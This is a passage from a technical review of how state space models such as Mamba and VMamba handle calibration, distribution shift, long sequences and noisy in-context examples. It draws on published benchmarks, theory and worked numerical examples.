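VMamba-B loses 45 points of accuracy on sketches. If it was calibrated on ImageNet, its average confidence would also have to fall by 45 points to stay calibrated. VMamba-B and ConvNeXt-B have almost the same accuracy on all five sets, so these figures can't show which of the two is better calibrated.

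The comparison also can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training. ViT-B learned from more data than the others, and models with that name can behave quite differently. The ViT-B in Du, Li and Xu (2024), *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, reached only 76.8% on ImageNet, nearly eight points less than the one in the table. That gap is presumably due to training, and a gap that large could easily come with a difference in calibration.

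### Why MambaVision's error could fall under shift

The MambaVision result has a simpler explanation than the benefits of a hybrid design. Distribution shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, so if a network starts out underconfident, its accuracy falls towards its confidence and its ECE shrinks. The numbers below are invented to show this effect. They assume that confidence and accuracy differ in the same direction in every bin, so ECE equals the overall gap between them.

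| | Familiar images: accuracy, confidence | Shifted images: accuracy, confidence | ECE, familiar → shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 84%, 70% | 36%, 40% | 14 → 4 points |
| Network 2 | 84%, 86% | 36%, 56% | 2 → 20 points |

Both networks lose 48 points of accuracy and 30 points of confidence under the shift. Network 1 looks robust only because it was 14 points underconfident before the shift. The table reproduces the contrast between MambaVision and the smaller ViTs, even though its two networks respond to unfamiliar images in the same way.

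This is a hypothesis about MambaVision, but other networks do behave this way. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six kinds of image classifier, none of them an SSM. On ImageNet, their ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094 and was underconfident, while their ViT was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. On ImageNetV2, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 in the three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 in the three older ones (Swin, ViT and ResNet). ECE also fell in the newer networks as artificial corruptions became more severe. ConvNeXt is purely convolutional, so the pattern does not require an SSM or a hybrid design.

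If the hypothesis is right, correcting a network's underconfidence on familiar images should also remove its apparent advantage. In the example, adding 14 points to Network 1's confidence everywhere would make it perfectly calibrated on familiar images but 18 points overconfident on shifted ones. Hekler and colleagues found something similar in EVA. A standard correction fitted on familiar images raised its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 under the two most severe levels of corruption.

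Testing this in MambaVision would require the signed gap between confidence and accuracy on each dataset. Malik and colleagues describe the size of the error in words but do not report its direction. If MambaVision were overconfident on ImageNet, the explanation above would fail, and their suggestion about hybrids would deserve more weight.

### Hospital records

The broadest direct comparison comes from medicine. Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, trained six networks of about 120 million parameters on patient histories. One was a Mamba and the other five were transformers, including a Llama-style model that, like the Mamba, learned to predict the next event. They then froze each network and fitted a logistic regression to its features for each of 14 medical predictions at Columbia University's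 medical center and six in MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital admissions from Boston. The predictions included death in hospital and readmission within 30 days.

The table gives each model's average rank for calibration (1 is best) and, for Columbia, its average calibration error with many and with few labelled patients. The baseline is the best of four conventional models, such as logistic regression on event counts.

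| Model | Rank, Columbia | Rank, MIMIC-IV | Error, many labels | Error, few labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 3.36 | 3.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Llama | 3.00 | 2.83 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| CEHR-GPT | 2.86 | 4.17 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| CEHR-BERT | 4.64 | 3.83 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| MOTOR | 4.71 | 4.67 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| CORE-BEHRT | 6.43 | 4.83 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Best baseline | 3.00 | 4.67 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Mamba ranks slightly behind Llama at both sites and ahead of most of the other transformers. With few labels, the difference of 0.01 between Mamba and Llama is small compared with the spread of about 0.04 in each model's results. All six networks are worse calibrated than the conventional baseline when labels are few, so the problem is not specific to SSMs.

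Two features of the design weaken this as evidence about Mamba. The probabilities come from the logistic regression, which Jeanselme and colleagues newly fitted on up to 100,000 labelled records, so good calibration may come more from the regression than from the underlying network. Some of the conditions are also rare. Ischemic stroke and one form of leukemia each affected under 1% of the patients considered, so a model could reach a calibration error near zero by giving every patient the average risk.

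The same study tested a natural shift by taking a Mamba trained on Stanford records and evaluating it at Columbia, where the researchers again fitted the final step on local patients. It did consistently worse than both the Mamba trained at Columbia and the conventional baseline. The two hospitals record care very differently, with events on 118 distinct days per patient per year in the Columbia data and 29 in the Stanford data. The study's written conclusion is about performance in general, not calibration specifically. The researchers did not transfer a transformer in the same way, so the result can't show whether the shift affects SSMs more than transformers.

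*Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure* (2025) compared sequence models at predicting clinical instability in the year after a first diagnosis of heart failure. Averaged over six hospitals, their Brier scores were nearly equal: 0.229 for Llama, 0.230 for BERT, 0.232 for Mamba-2 and 0.233 for Mamba. Mamba's score varied far more between hospitals, from 0.220 to 0.247, than the average score varied between architectures. None of these scores is good, since predicting 50% for every patient would give 0.25. Similar Brier scores also do not prove that the models are equally well calibrated.

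There appears to be no published ECE measurement for Mamba or hybrid language models, on familiar or shifted text. The hospital results are a poor substitute because a language model's probabilities come directly from a softmax over its vocabulary, without a final logistic regression fitted to the task.

### Accuracy under shift

SSMs often stay accurate under shift, which may be why people expect them to be well calibrated too. Malik and colleagues applied 19 kinds of corruption to ImageNet pictures, including noise, blur, fog and compression, and scaled the errors so that ResNet-50, an older network, scores 100. Among the Tiny models, VMamba-T averaged 65, ConvNeXt-T 68, Swin-T 78 and ViT-T 154. Among the Base models, ViT-B had the lowest error, at 42, and VMamba-B scored 54.

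MambaVision looks less robust in the detailed results than in the summary. The published average for MambaVision-S is 50.5 (lower is better), which would make it the best of the Small models. But the 19 individual scores in the same table average 67, which would put it behind VMamba-S, ConvNeXt-S and Swin-S. The published averages for the Tiny and Base versions are also lower than their individual scores imply, while those for VMamba-T and VMamba-S match. MambaVision-S does especially badly on Gaussian noise, where it scores 110, worse than ResNet-50, compared with 38 for VMamba-S. The results of a hybrid like MambaVision are therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of a pure SSM, and perhaps to its calibration.

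Du and colleagues also found an advantage for VMamba, but it shrank with model size. On ImageNet-A, VMamba-T was 5.8 points more accurate than Swin-T, while VMamba-B was 0.6 points less accurate than Swin-B. Their accuracies on the shifted sets are far higher than those in the table above. For example, they report 27.0% for VMamba-T on ImageNet-A, while the table gives 12.1%. One possible reason is that ImageNet-A covers only 200 of the 1,000 classes, and some evaluators remove the other 800 before computing the softmax. Removing them raises both confidence and accuracy, so neither accuracy nor ECE would be comparable between a study that removes them and one that does not.

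Other studies are less favourable. *RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) compared networks pretrained with the DINO method and found that ViT was the most accurate under shift, followed by Mamba. *Can Visual Mamba Improve AI-Generated Image Detection?* (Keita, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mamba-based detectors did well overall but had difficulty generalising across data distributions.

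*State-space models are accurate and efficient neural operators for dynamical systems* (Hu, Daryakenari and colleagues, 2024) compared Mamba with 11 other models on numerical prediction for systems such as pendulums, neurons and the chaotic Lorenz equations. Some tests used cases from a different distribution than the training data, moved cases away from that data step by step, or ran for longer than the training examples. Mamba was among the three best models in all but one test. The tests measured the error of a single predicted value, with no interval around it.

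Low error after a shift doesn't guarantee good intervals. Suppose the standard deviation of one forecaster's errors rises from 1 to 1.5 after a shift, while that of a second forecaster's errors rises from 2 to 2.2. Both give 90% intervals sized to their errors before the shift. If the errors are normal and centred on zero, the first forecaster's coverage falls to 73% and the second's only to 87%, even though the first is still more accurate.

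### Frozen features and unfamiliar inputs

Detectors based on feature distance need familiar and unfamiliar inputs to occupy different parts of the network's feature space. *Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) raises doubts about whether they do in Mamba. Wagh and Singh ran sentences through a frozen Mamba language model with 130 million parameters and took the hidden state after the last word. Across 1,000 pairs of sentences, the average cosine similarity between states was 0.9999, equivalent to an angle of less than one degree. For sentences about a cat and about quantum entanglement, the first entries of the states differed only in the fourth decimal place.

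Wagh and Singh then trained a small classifier on these states to judge whether sentences are grammatical. It put all 1,043 test sentences in one class, though 322 belonged in the other. Averaging the model's outputs over all words worked better, with a correlation of 0.25 between predictions and labels, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same method gave 0.48 with RoBERTa, a transformer of similar size. They suspect that the recurrence pushes every input's contribution in much the same direction, but did not test this.

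Their other results show that states and outputs can retain information even when their cosine similarity is near 1. In a single run, a classifier using the same kind of final state told positive from negative film reviews with 79% accuracy, which would be impossible with a constant input. Outputs taken every 32 words had an average cosine of 0.9999, yet the grammar classifier reached a correlation of 0.25 using them. It is unclear how far the effect extends beyond the raw state. For outputs averaged over the words, the mean cosine was 0.453 across ten unrelated sentences but 0.9966 across 1,500 pairs from a sentence-similarity benchmark. Many of those pairs are close in meaning, which may explain part of the difference.

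Whether such features make a detector fail depends on the distance it uses. Suppose every feature vector has a first entry of 100, and a second entry that is near 0 for familiar inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and near 1 for unfamiliar ones. The cosine between a familiar and an unfamiliar vector is about 0.99995, but their second entries differ by about ten standard deviations. Mahalanobis distance separates the two groups almost perfectly because it accounts for how little the second entry normally varies. If the first entry varied between 90 and 110, Euclidean distance would mostly measure that variation and could miss the unfamiliar inputs. Mahalanobis distance still needs enough training data to estimate the small variations and enough numerical precision to preserve them.

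Wagh and Singh did not test OOD detection, and they studied one text model without fine-tuning. Image models may organise their features differently. Yu and Park (2026), in *Norm or Direction?*, found that VMamba encodes class differences mainly in the direction of its feature vectors, while the longest vectors tend to come from the image background. A detector that relies on vector length could therefore react to an unusual background and miss an unusual object. There appears to be no published benchmark of OOD detection with vision SSMs, so anyone who wants to use feature distance with an SSM should first measure AUROC and false alarms on their own shifted data and compare several distances.

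## How shifted inputs disturb the state and the stated confidence

The few published measurements don't settle whether SSMs lose calibration more easily than other networks, but the layer's equations show how a shifted input can affect the stated confidence. In S4, the shift changes only the signal passing through the filter, while in Mamba it also changes the filter itself. Some papers conclude that this makes errors build up, and others that Mamba keeps them small. Much of the disagreement arises because the papers study different kinds of shift.

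### A fixed filter

Take the one-entry S4 layer with A = −1, B = 1 and Δ = 0.1, which keeps 90% of its state at each step and adds 10% of the new input. Suppose a replacement sensor reads 2 degrees too high. After n readings the state is too high by

2 × (1 − 0.905ⁿ)

which is 0.19 degrees after one reading, 1.3 after ten and 1.9 after thirty. The layer is linear, so its response to the signal plus the offset is the sum of its responses to each, and the error is the same whether the true temperature is steady or swinging. Once someone repairs the sensor, the error fades by about 10% per reading.

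The later layers turn an error in the state into a change in confidence. Suppose the output layer computes a score of 4h from the state h and converts it to a probability with the logistic function, the two-class version of the softmax. A state of 0.5 gives 88%. If new equipment reports in units half the size, every input doubles. The state then rises to 1 and the probability to 98%, though the evidence is no better. Many networks normalise values between layers, which can cancel a uniform change of scale but not a change in the shape of the signal.

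### When the input also sets the filter

Because Mamba computes Δ, B and C from the current input, a shift can alter all three, and their effects multiply. *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the layer's output as a sum in which every term contains the input three times: once directly, once through B and once through C. Leaving aside any change in Δ, doubling every input multiplies those products by eight, but only doubles the output of S4. Mamba networks normalise the input to each block, so a simple change of units should not have this effect in practice, but a shift that changes the pattern of the input still affects all three parameters.

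The step size is the easiest of the input-dependent parameters to follow by hand. With A = −1 and Δ = softplus(z), where z is a linear function of the input, the layer keeps a fraction 1/(1 + e^z) of its state at each step. It keeps about 90% at z = −2.25 and about 12% at z = 2.

Suppose a pump monitor has one state entry, h, that stores whether a pressure spike has occurred. A spike sets h to 1. Routine readings then add nothing to h and give z = −2.25, but the sixth reading after the spike is unfamiliar and gives z = 2. The output layer computes the probability of a fault from the score 8h − 2.

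| Step size | State after 5 readings | After the unfamiliar 6th | After 10 | Fault probability after the 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 92% |
| Set by the input | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 19% |

A pump that never had a spike has a state of 0 and a fault probability of 12%. The output layer receives almost the same input whether a spike was erased from the state or never happened. The 19% fault probability may have been well calibrated on the training data, where a state near 0 usually meant a healthy pump. After the shift, pumps that did have a spike also end up with a state near 0, and the model assigns an 81% probability that they are healthy.

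An unfamiliar input can also have the opposite effect and leave the state almost unchanged. At z = −6, the layer keeps 99.75% of its state and gives the new reading a weight of 0.25%. After a hundred such readings, 78% of the old state remains. The model then keeps giving the same answer as before the shift, with about the same confidence.

The learned weights determine which of these happens. Both effects are weaker in a full-size layer because each channel has its own Δ and holds entries with different decay rates. For an entry with A = −0.1, an input with z = 2 preserves 81% of the state. One unfamiliar input can therefore wipe out the fast-decaying entries of a channel and barely change the slow ones.

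Training shapes z only for patterns in the training data. Shandirasegaran and colleagues prove this for a simplified one-layer Mamba followed by a small network. When the label depends on which of two patterns occurs more often, training raises z for both and leaves it near zero or lower for irrelevant patterns. When the label depends on how close together the relevant tokens lie, training lowers z for the irrelevant ones. In both cases the trained model reaches zero loss on new sequences if they come from the training distribution.

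In this set-up, the weights that produce z start at zero, and gradient descent moves them only in directions that occur in the training tokens. This suggests that a token in an entirely new direction would give z = 0 and erase half the state, compared with only 2% for a familiar irrelevant token with z = −4. Full Mamba models add a learned bias to z, so the default fraction erased need not be one half, but training never tests that default on tokens in new directions.

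### The case that differences build up

Guo, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *START*, study domain generalisation, in which a model trains on several kinds of data (source domains) and then faces a kind it has not seen (the target domain). A common benchmark is PACS, which has 9,991 pictures of seven classes in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The model trains on three styles, and the test uses the fourth. They start from a bound on the target risk:

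R_T ≤ Σ_n π_n R_n + d(T, T̄) + max_{i,j} d(S_i, S_j) + 2λ + σ

R_T is the expected loss on the target domain and R_n the expected loss on source domain n. T̄ is the mixture of source domains closest to the target, with weights π_n. The term λ depends on the sample size, and σ is the smallest combined loss that a single model could reach on source and target. The distance d between two domains is based on their features at each token position. It is the largest difference in the average of any function from a restricted class, averaged over positions.

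Nothing in this inequality is specific to Mamba. The input-dependent matrices enter through a separate argument about d, which rests on three simplifications: a single selective layer, each domain reduced to its average input, and neighbouring tokens that differ little. If the outputs for source and target differ by β after one token, the difference after the next is

|(1 + Δ_S A) β + (Δ_S − Δ_T) A y_T + (C_S Δ_S B_S x_S − C_T Δ_T B_T x_T)|

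where y_T is the target output after the earlier token. The first term carries over the old difference. The second comes from the two domains' different step sizes, and the third from what the new token adds in each domain. Guo and colleagues conclude that the recurrence accumulates and amplifies domain-specific information.

The formula supports accumulation better than amplification. A is negative, so with a small step the factor 1 + ΔA is below 1 and the old difference shrinks. With A = −1 and Δ = 0.1, if the other two terms add 0.05 at every token, the total difference levels off at 0.5, ten times the contribution of one token.

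The simplifications are also weakest for abrupt shifts, such as a sensor failure, because neighbouring tokens are not similar at that moment. At Δ = 2, the approximate factor is −1, but the layer actually keeps 13.5% of its state. Reducing each domain to its average also hides differences in spread, so two sensors with the same mean reading but very different noise would count as the same domain.

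START, the training method built on this analysis, perturbs the tokens that most affect the matrices. In half of the training samples, it selects the top 75% of tokens by saliency and replaces their mean and spread with a blend of their own and another image's. START-M computes saliency as the product of C, Δ, B and x, while START-X uses the activation x alone. Both versions apply only during training. The printed formulas swap the mean with the spread and perturb the unselected tokens, so the written description is a better guide for reimplementing the method.

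The table shows accuracy on PACS, averaged over the four target styles, and the gaps between domains in the last block of VMamba. MixStyle is an older method that perturbs every token, and DSU and ALOFT are other augmentation methods.

| Training method | Accuracy | Gap in Δ | Gap in B | Gap in C | Gap in output features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.94% | 1.48 | 1.52 | 2.08 | 2.97 |
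| MixStyle | 90.94% | 1.73 | 1.36 | 1.90 | 1.91 |
| DSU | 90.71% | 1.38 | 1.28 | 2.18 | 1.59 |
| ALOFT | 90.89% | 1.37 | 1.25 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| START-M | 91.77% | 1.16 | 0.98 | 1.80 | 1.30 |
| START-X | 91.72% | 1.23 | 0.91 | 1.52 | 1.37 |

START has the smallest gaps and the best accuracy, as the theory predicts. The other results fit the theory less well: MixStyle gained a full point of accuracy while its gap in Δ grew, and DSU and ALOFT also gained accuracy while their gaps in C grew. MixStyle does not use the matrices to choose tokens, yet it achieved more than half of START-M's 1.83-point improvement. Choosing the same share of tokens at random gave 90.81%, so selection by saliency seems to matter. An adapted START also raised the accuracy of a transformer, DeiT-Small, from 85.85% to 87.05%, so the benefit does not show that Mamba has a special weakness.

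Long, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DGMamba*, attribute the problem to the hidden state instead. They argue that the state carries domain-specific information from token to token, where it can accumulate. Their rule, Hidden State Suppressing, reduces the influence of some entries on the output by multiplying an entry's readout by its coefficient unless that coefficient exceeds a threshold. The published formula uses ΔA as the coefficient, but ΔA is negative in Mamba, so a threshold of 0 would change every entry's readout, and in their results that threshold leaves accuracy at the baseline. The coefficient is presumably the retained share, exp(ΔA). If so, at their best threshold of 0.25, an entry that has just kept 12% of its content would have its readout cut to 12%. In the pump example, this would make the erased entry count for even less.

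In an ablation on PACS, plain VMamba reached 89.4% accuracy, suppression alone raised this to 90.8%, and the full method reached 91.0%. The full method also shuffles background patches and swaps them between domains. Shuffling alone gave 90.5%, and swapping alone gave 90.4%. Suppression helped most on art paintings, where accuracy rose from 88.2% to 90.4%, and on sketches, where it rose from 84.9% to 87.1%. At the same threshold, removing the selected entries gave 90.1% and shrinking them gave 90.8%, so those entries still held useful information.

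These gains are small compared with the uncertainty about the baseline. Elsewhere in the same paper, Long and colleagues give plain VMamba's accuracy on PACS as 87.7%, and their two baselines differ by more than the whole improvement. Neither they nor Guo and colleagues report confidence. If START made an overconfident model 1.8 points more accurate and 4 points more confident, the model's calibration would get worse.

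### The case that differences fade

Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024) reach a more reassuring result in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*. They prove that Mamba's Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate, is never positive. A positive exponent would mean that tiny differences grow exponentially, as in chaotic weather models. The derivative of one state with respect to the previous one is exp(ΔA), where Δ is the step size, and over many steps these factors multiply to exp(A × the sum of the step sizes). Since A is never positive and Δ is never negative, the product can't exceed 1, and a disturbance fades at the same rate as everything else in the state.

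The proof assumes a small change to the state and input at one moment and treats the later step sizes as fixed. Within a single layer, a disturbance of any size decays after that moment, because later step sizes depend on later inputs and not on the state. The proof does not limit the size of the first jump or cover a lasting shift, which changes the inputs, and so Δ and B, at every step. In a stack of layers, even a brief shift becomes a lasting one for the layers above the first, because the first layer's output stays altered until its state recovers. Separately, the state can drift on sequences far longer than those in training, even when each input is familiar.

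Halloran and colleagues tested the effect of rounding by comparing models in full 32-bit precision with the same models in 16-bit formats on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With one common 16-bit format, accuracy changed by an average of 0.10 percentage points for Mamba and 0.13 for Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text. With the coarser format, it changed by 0.48 points for Mamba and 0.41 for Pythia. After fine-tuning in reduced precision, Mamba's changes were smaller than Pythia's in both formats. These results are useful evidence about numerical noise, but rounding is a much milder disturbance than a distribution shift such as a new hospital or a failed sensor.

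Results on adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters on purpose, are less reassuring. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (2024) derives a fixed upper limit on the output error of stable SSMs with constant parameters, such as S4, but finds that Mamba's input-dependent parameters may let the error explode. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) studies Spacetime, an SSM forecaster that feeds its own predictions back in as inputs. The bound on Spacetime's error can grow exponentially with input length and forecast horizon. Both results are compatible with the Lyapunov theorem, which applies to a single small disturbance with fixed step sizes. An attacker can change every input, and a forecaster that uses its own output as input can carry its errors into later predictions.

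### When selection filters out bad inputs

The gate that can erase a memory can also protect it. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from labelled examples in its input without changing its weights. Some examples contain an outlier that corrupts the label. In one such attack, every film review that mentions James Bond is labelled "positive", regardless of its content.

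Li and colleagues' one-layer Mamba uses the gate from the pump example. The weight of example i in the final answer is its gate value z, multiplied by the share of the state that each later example keeps. During training, some examples contain outliers with random labels, and the model learns to give those examples a very low z. This keeps them out of the state and leaves the earlier, clean examples in place. Li and colleagues prove that the trained model can classify accurately even when most examples are corrupted. For a linear transformer, the same model without the gate, the guarantee holds only when fewer than half are corrupted. They note that large transformers can also be robust with suitable training, so the result is about the gate, not transformers in general.

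In simulations where 60% of examples were corrupted in training, Mamba's error stayed below 1% even when nearly 80% were corrupted at test time, a higher share than the theorem guarantees. Its advantage over the linear transformer was smaller on real film reviews. With three quarters of the examples corrupted, a three-layer Mamba was 74.1% accurate when the corrupted examples came first and 72.0% when they came last, next to the query. The linear transformer scored 70.2% and 69.8%. Position matters more for Mamba because its gate gives less weight to examples further from the query, and corrupted examples near the query push the clean ones further away.

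The guarantee covers a new test outlier only if it contains a combination of the training outliers whose coefficients add up to a positive number, and is at least as strong as they were. The gate has learned to close for those directions. The theorem gives no guarantee for an outlier that has nothing in common with them, and one pointing the opposite way could raise z and open the gate. This partly reconciles the result with START, because selection can suppress a nuisance that resembles one from training and can respond badly to one that doesn't. For example, a pump monitor trained with occasional radio interference might ignore a stronger burst of the same interference but still lose its memory when a new valve changes the shape of the signal.

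### Why a stable model can be confidently wrong

Stability limits how far a model's output changes, but calibration under shift often requires the output to change. For example, a model that outputs "no fault" with 99% confidence regardless of its input is perfectly stable, and it is calibrated if 99% of pumps are healthy. If a bad batch of parts reduces the healthy share to 60%, the model's confidence stays at 99%, so it is overconfident by 39 points.

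The pump example with the erased memory shows the same thing inside the layer. Right after the unfamiliar reading, the intact and erased states differ by 0.48. Four readings later they differ by 0.32, and thirty readings after the spike they differ by about 0.04. The difference fades as the Lyapunov analysis predicts, but the states converge because the intact state also loses its record of the spike, not because the erased state recovers it. Both states then lead to a low fault probability, even though the pump has a fault.

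Confidence can be extreme even when the state is bounded. With a score of 8h − 2, for example, a state h between 0 and 1 can produce any fault probability from 12% to 99.8%. When the relation between input and outcome shifts, the inputs may look exactly as they did in training. The state is then the same as it would have been before the shift, so no analysis of its sensitivity to inputs can reveal the problem.

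### Different inputs use different parts of the state

A correction fitted on familiar data assumes that the parts of the model it relies on mean the same thing on other data. Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, measured how much a model's use of its state changes from one text to another. In the original Mamba, each channel has 16 state entries that do not interact, so the channel's output is exactly the sum of their contributions plus a term that bypasses the state. Bhattacharya could therefore calculate the error from dropping any set of entries without rerunning the model for each set.

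Bhattacharya compared two ways of keeping half of the entries, using windows of 1,024 tokens from English prose, program code and technical text. One method kept a fixed set, chosen for its average contribution on separate calibration windows. The other chose a new set for each window based on that window's own contributions. At the most affected layer of each of eight models, the fixed set had roughly twice the error of the tailored set. Part of the tailored set's advantage comes from choosing its entries on the same text used to score them.

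To find the cause, he held each of the three input-dependent quantities at its average and again measured the ratio of tailored error to fixed-set error. A ratio of 1 means the fixed set does as well as the tailored one, so the important entries no longer change.

| Quantity held constant | Mamba, 130M parameters | Mamba-2, 130M | Mamba-2, 780M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
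| C | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Δ | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Most of the change comes from B, some from C, and almost none from Δ. This qualifies the pump example without contradicting it, because all entries in a channel share the same Δ, and a large Δ can empty many of them without much changing which ones matter most. That loss would hardly affect Bhattacharya's ratio. His result suggests that, for ordinary changes of text, studies of the effects of a shift should record B and C as well as Δ.

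Calibration corrections that read the state itself are most at risk. Suppose an engineer trains a small model to predict errors from the state entries that were most informative on news articles. On program code, other entries may be more informative, and the predictor would then be reading the wrong ones. The slow entries, which hold the long-term memory, changed most in importance. Fitting a separate set of entries for each kind of text recovered only 2% to 6% of the tailored set's advantage in predicting text, because the important entries also change within a single kind. Choosing the set from the first half of a window and applying it to the second recovered 18% to 26%, so a correction that keeps updating in use may work better than a fixed one.

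This is an inference, since Bhattacharya measured output error and prediction quality, not confidence. A correction that only rescales the final scores may be less exposed because it does not select state entries. In the smaller Mamba models, the last layers also used much the same entries for every text, which favours corrections that use those layers. A simple classifier could tell prose, code and technical text apart from the entries' contributions with 99.7% accuracy. However, these three kinds of text are easy to distinguish, so the result does not show that the same signal would reveal a subtle or unknown shift.

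### What the theory leaves open about calibration

None of these papers derives a bound on the gap between confidence and accuracy. Halloran and colleagues bound the growth of a small disturbance. The models in the two analyses of trained gates output a score whose sign gives the class, so they have no probability to calibrate. A guarantee of low error limits overconfidence but not underconfidence. Average confidence can't exceed 100%, so a model with a 1% error rate can be overconfident by at most one percentage point overall. The guarantee holds only under the theorem's conditions, which an unfamiliar shift may break.

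START's bound comes closest, because it covers risk in a new domain. If the loss is the squared difference between probability and outcome, the risk is the Brier score, which is the average squared calibration gap plus a nonnegative remainder. A limit on the risk therefore also limits the average squared gap, but only weakly. A risk of 0.16 would allow a typical gap of 0.4, while the classifier in the measurement section with almost the same Brier score had a typical gap of only 0.1. Guo and colleagues do not calculate a value for their bound, and two of its terms depend on the unseen domain.

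Bhattacharya's method of holding one quantity constant could test the connection directly. An experimenter would run a trained Mamba on familiar and shifted data, replace Δ, B and C in turn with their averages from training, and record the calibration gap (average confidence minus accuracy) each time. If holding the step size Δ constant removed much of the overconfidence on shifted data but had little effect on familiar data, Δ would be a likely cause. The experimenter would also need to track accuracy separately, because holding a quantity constant may make the model worse at the task, and that alone could shrink or widen the gap.

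## Sequences longer than those seen in training

A long sequence can amount to a distribution shift even when every input in it is familiar. The 10,000th word of a novel is no more unusual than the 100th, but an SSM trained on 2,000-word passages has never processed a word with a state that carries the effects of 9,999 others. Since the model's output depends only on the current input and the state, the state must be the cause if predictions get worse while the inputs stay ordinary.

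Mamba remained perfectly accurate on Gu and Dao's artificial recall task when sequences were about 4,000 times as long as those in training, but tests on language soon showed that length could still be a problem.

### What happens past the training length

In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba with a state about eight times larger, on passkey retrieval. They hid a five-digit number among filler sentences such as "The grass is green" and asked for it at the end. All but the smallest model retrieved it almost perfectly up to 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but poorly or not at all beyond 16,000. At those longer lengths the models could not retrieve even a passkey close to the end, although a recurrence that simply forgets should lose old tokens and keep recent ones.

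Chen and colleagues give the training length of these models as 8,000 tokens. Two later papers, one of them co-written by a designer of Mamba-2, give about 2,000. If the shorter figure is right, the models worked on sequences up to four times their training length before they failed.

Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2024), in *DeciMamba*, measured perplexity on the last 100 tokens of each stretch of text from PG-19, a collection of books. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss, and a perplexity of 10 is equivalent to guessing among ten equally likely tokens. A Mamba with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens, had a perplexity of 10.5 at 4,000 tokens, 14.4 at 8,000, 18.4 at 10,000 and over 100 from 20,000 on. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Modulation*, report a slower rise for the same model, to 17.5 at 16,000 tokens and 59.8 at 32,000.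 Averaging over whole stretches of text would make the rise slower, though the two evaluations may differ in other ways too.

Researchers have found several remedies since those 2024 results, but newly trained models still fail without them. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) describes models with about three billion parameters that trained on 1,024-token sequences and generate text in blocks of 32 tokens. The Mamba version retrieved 99% of passkeys at the training length, 76% at twice that length and 22% at 16 times. A version with attention, the mechanism in transformers, fell to 12% at twice the training length. At 16 times the training length, the Mamba version still retrieved 99% of passkeys placed at the very end. The test placed passkeys at five depths equally often, so the final depth accounts for almost 20 of the 22 percentage points, and accuracy at the other four averages about 3%.

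The problem also occurs with images. Rathjens, Schiewer and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction*, trained small Mamba models to reconstruct a handwritten character from up to 1,024 randomly placed patches of it. The reconstructions kept improving up to about twice that number of patches, but beyond roughly four times that number, they were worse than predicting the average patch everywhere.

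### Too much forgetting, or too little

One explanation is that a token's contribution to the state decays as later step sizes add up. The share that remains is exp(A × the sum of those step sizes). With A = −1 and a step size Δ of 0.0005, the sum over 2,000 tokens is 1, and 37% of the first token's contribution remains. Over 16,000 tokens the sum is 8, and 0.03% remains.

In *LongMamba*, Ye, Xia and colleagues (2025) saw this pattern in a 130-million-parameter Mamba. Most of its channels respond only to nearby tokens at any length. Others, which they call global channels, draw on nearly the whole sequence at 2,000 tokens but can't cover 16,000. Ben-Kish and colleagues found that in the two layers with the longest reach, the sum of the step sizes grows exponentially with length. The sum would grow only linearly if the average step size stayed the same, so the deeper layers must be producing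 larger steps, presumably because changes in the states below them alter their inputs.

Decay explains why a model fails to retrieve a distant passkey, but it does not by itself explain a perplexity above 100. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) point out in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* that a model that used only the most recent stretch of text, equal in length to its training sequences, should still predict reasonably well.

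Chen and colleagues found that a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters forgets too little. Its layers consist of heads, which are groups of channels that share a decay rate. In one layer, three of the eight heads they plotted kept over 99.7% of the first token after 8,000 tokens. Stored tokens interfere with one another because a layer can't write thousands of them in directions that are all perpendicular. The interference is harmless with few tokens, but with many it can overwhelm the token the layer is retrieving. Chen and colleagues argue that the state is too large for the training length, so the model does well in training without learning to forget.

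They tested this by forcing the model to forget. Without retraining, they multiplied every retention factor by 0.9999 and the weight of every new token by 0.75. Over 32,000 tokens, a factor of 0.9999 shrinks a memory to 4% of what it would have been. Loss improved on long texts but got somewhat worse on short ones. They also trained a model from scratch on 512-token sequences. As training went on, retrieval improved within 512 tokens but slowly got worse beyond them, which looks like overfitting.

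The training length a model needed to learn to forget rose linearly with the size of its state. The fitted line gives about 20,000 tokens for a state of 4.8 million numbers and 62,000 for one of 12.9 million. But the fit rests on only a few models and gives a negative length for the smallest model studied. Rathjens and colleagues used much smaller networks and found that state size had no observable effect on length generalisation.

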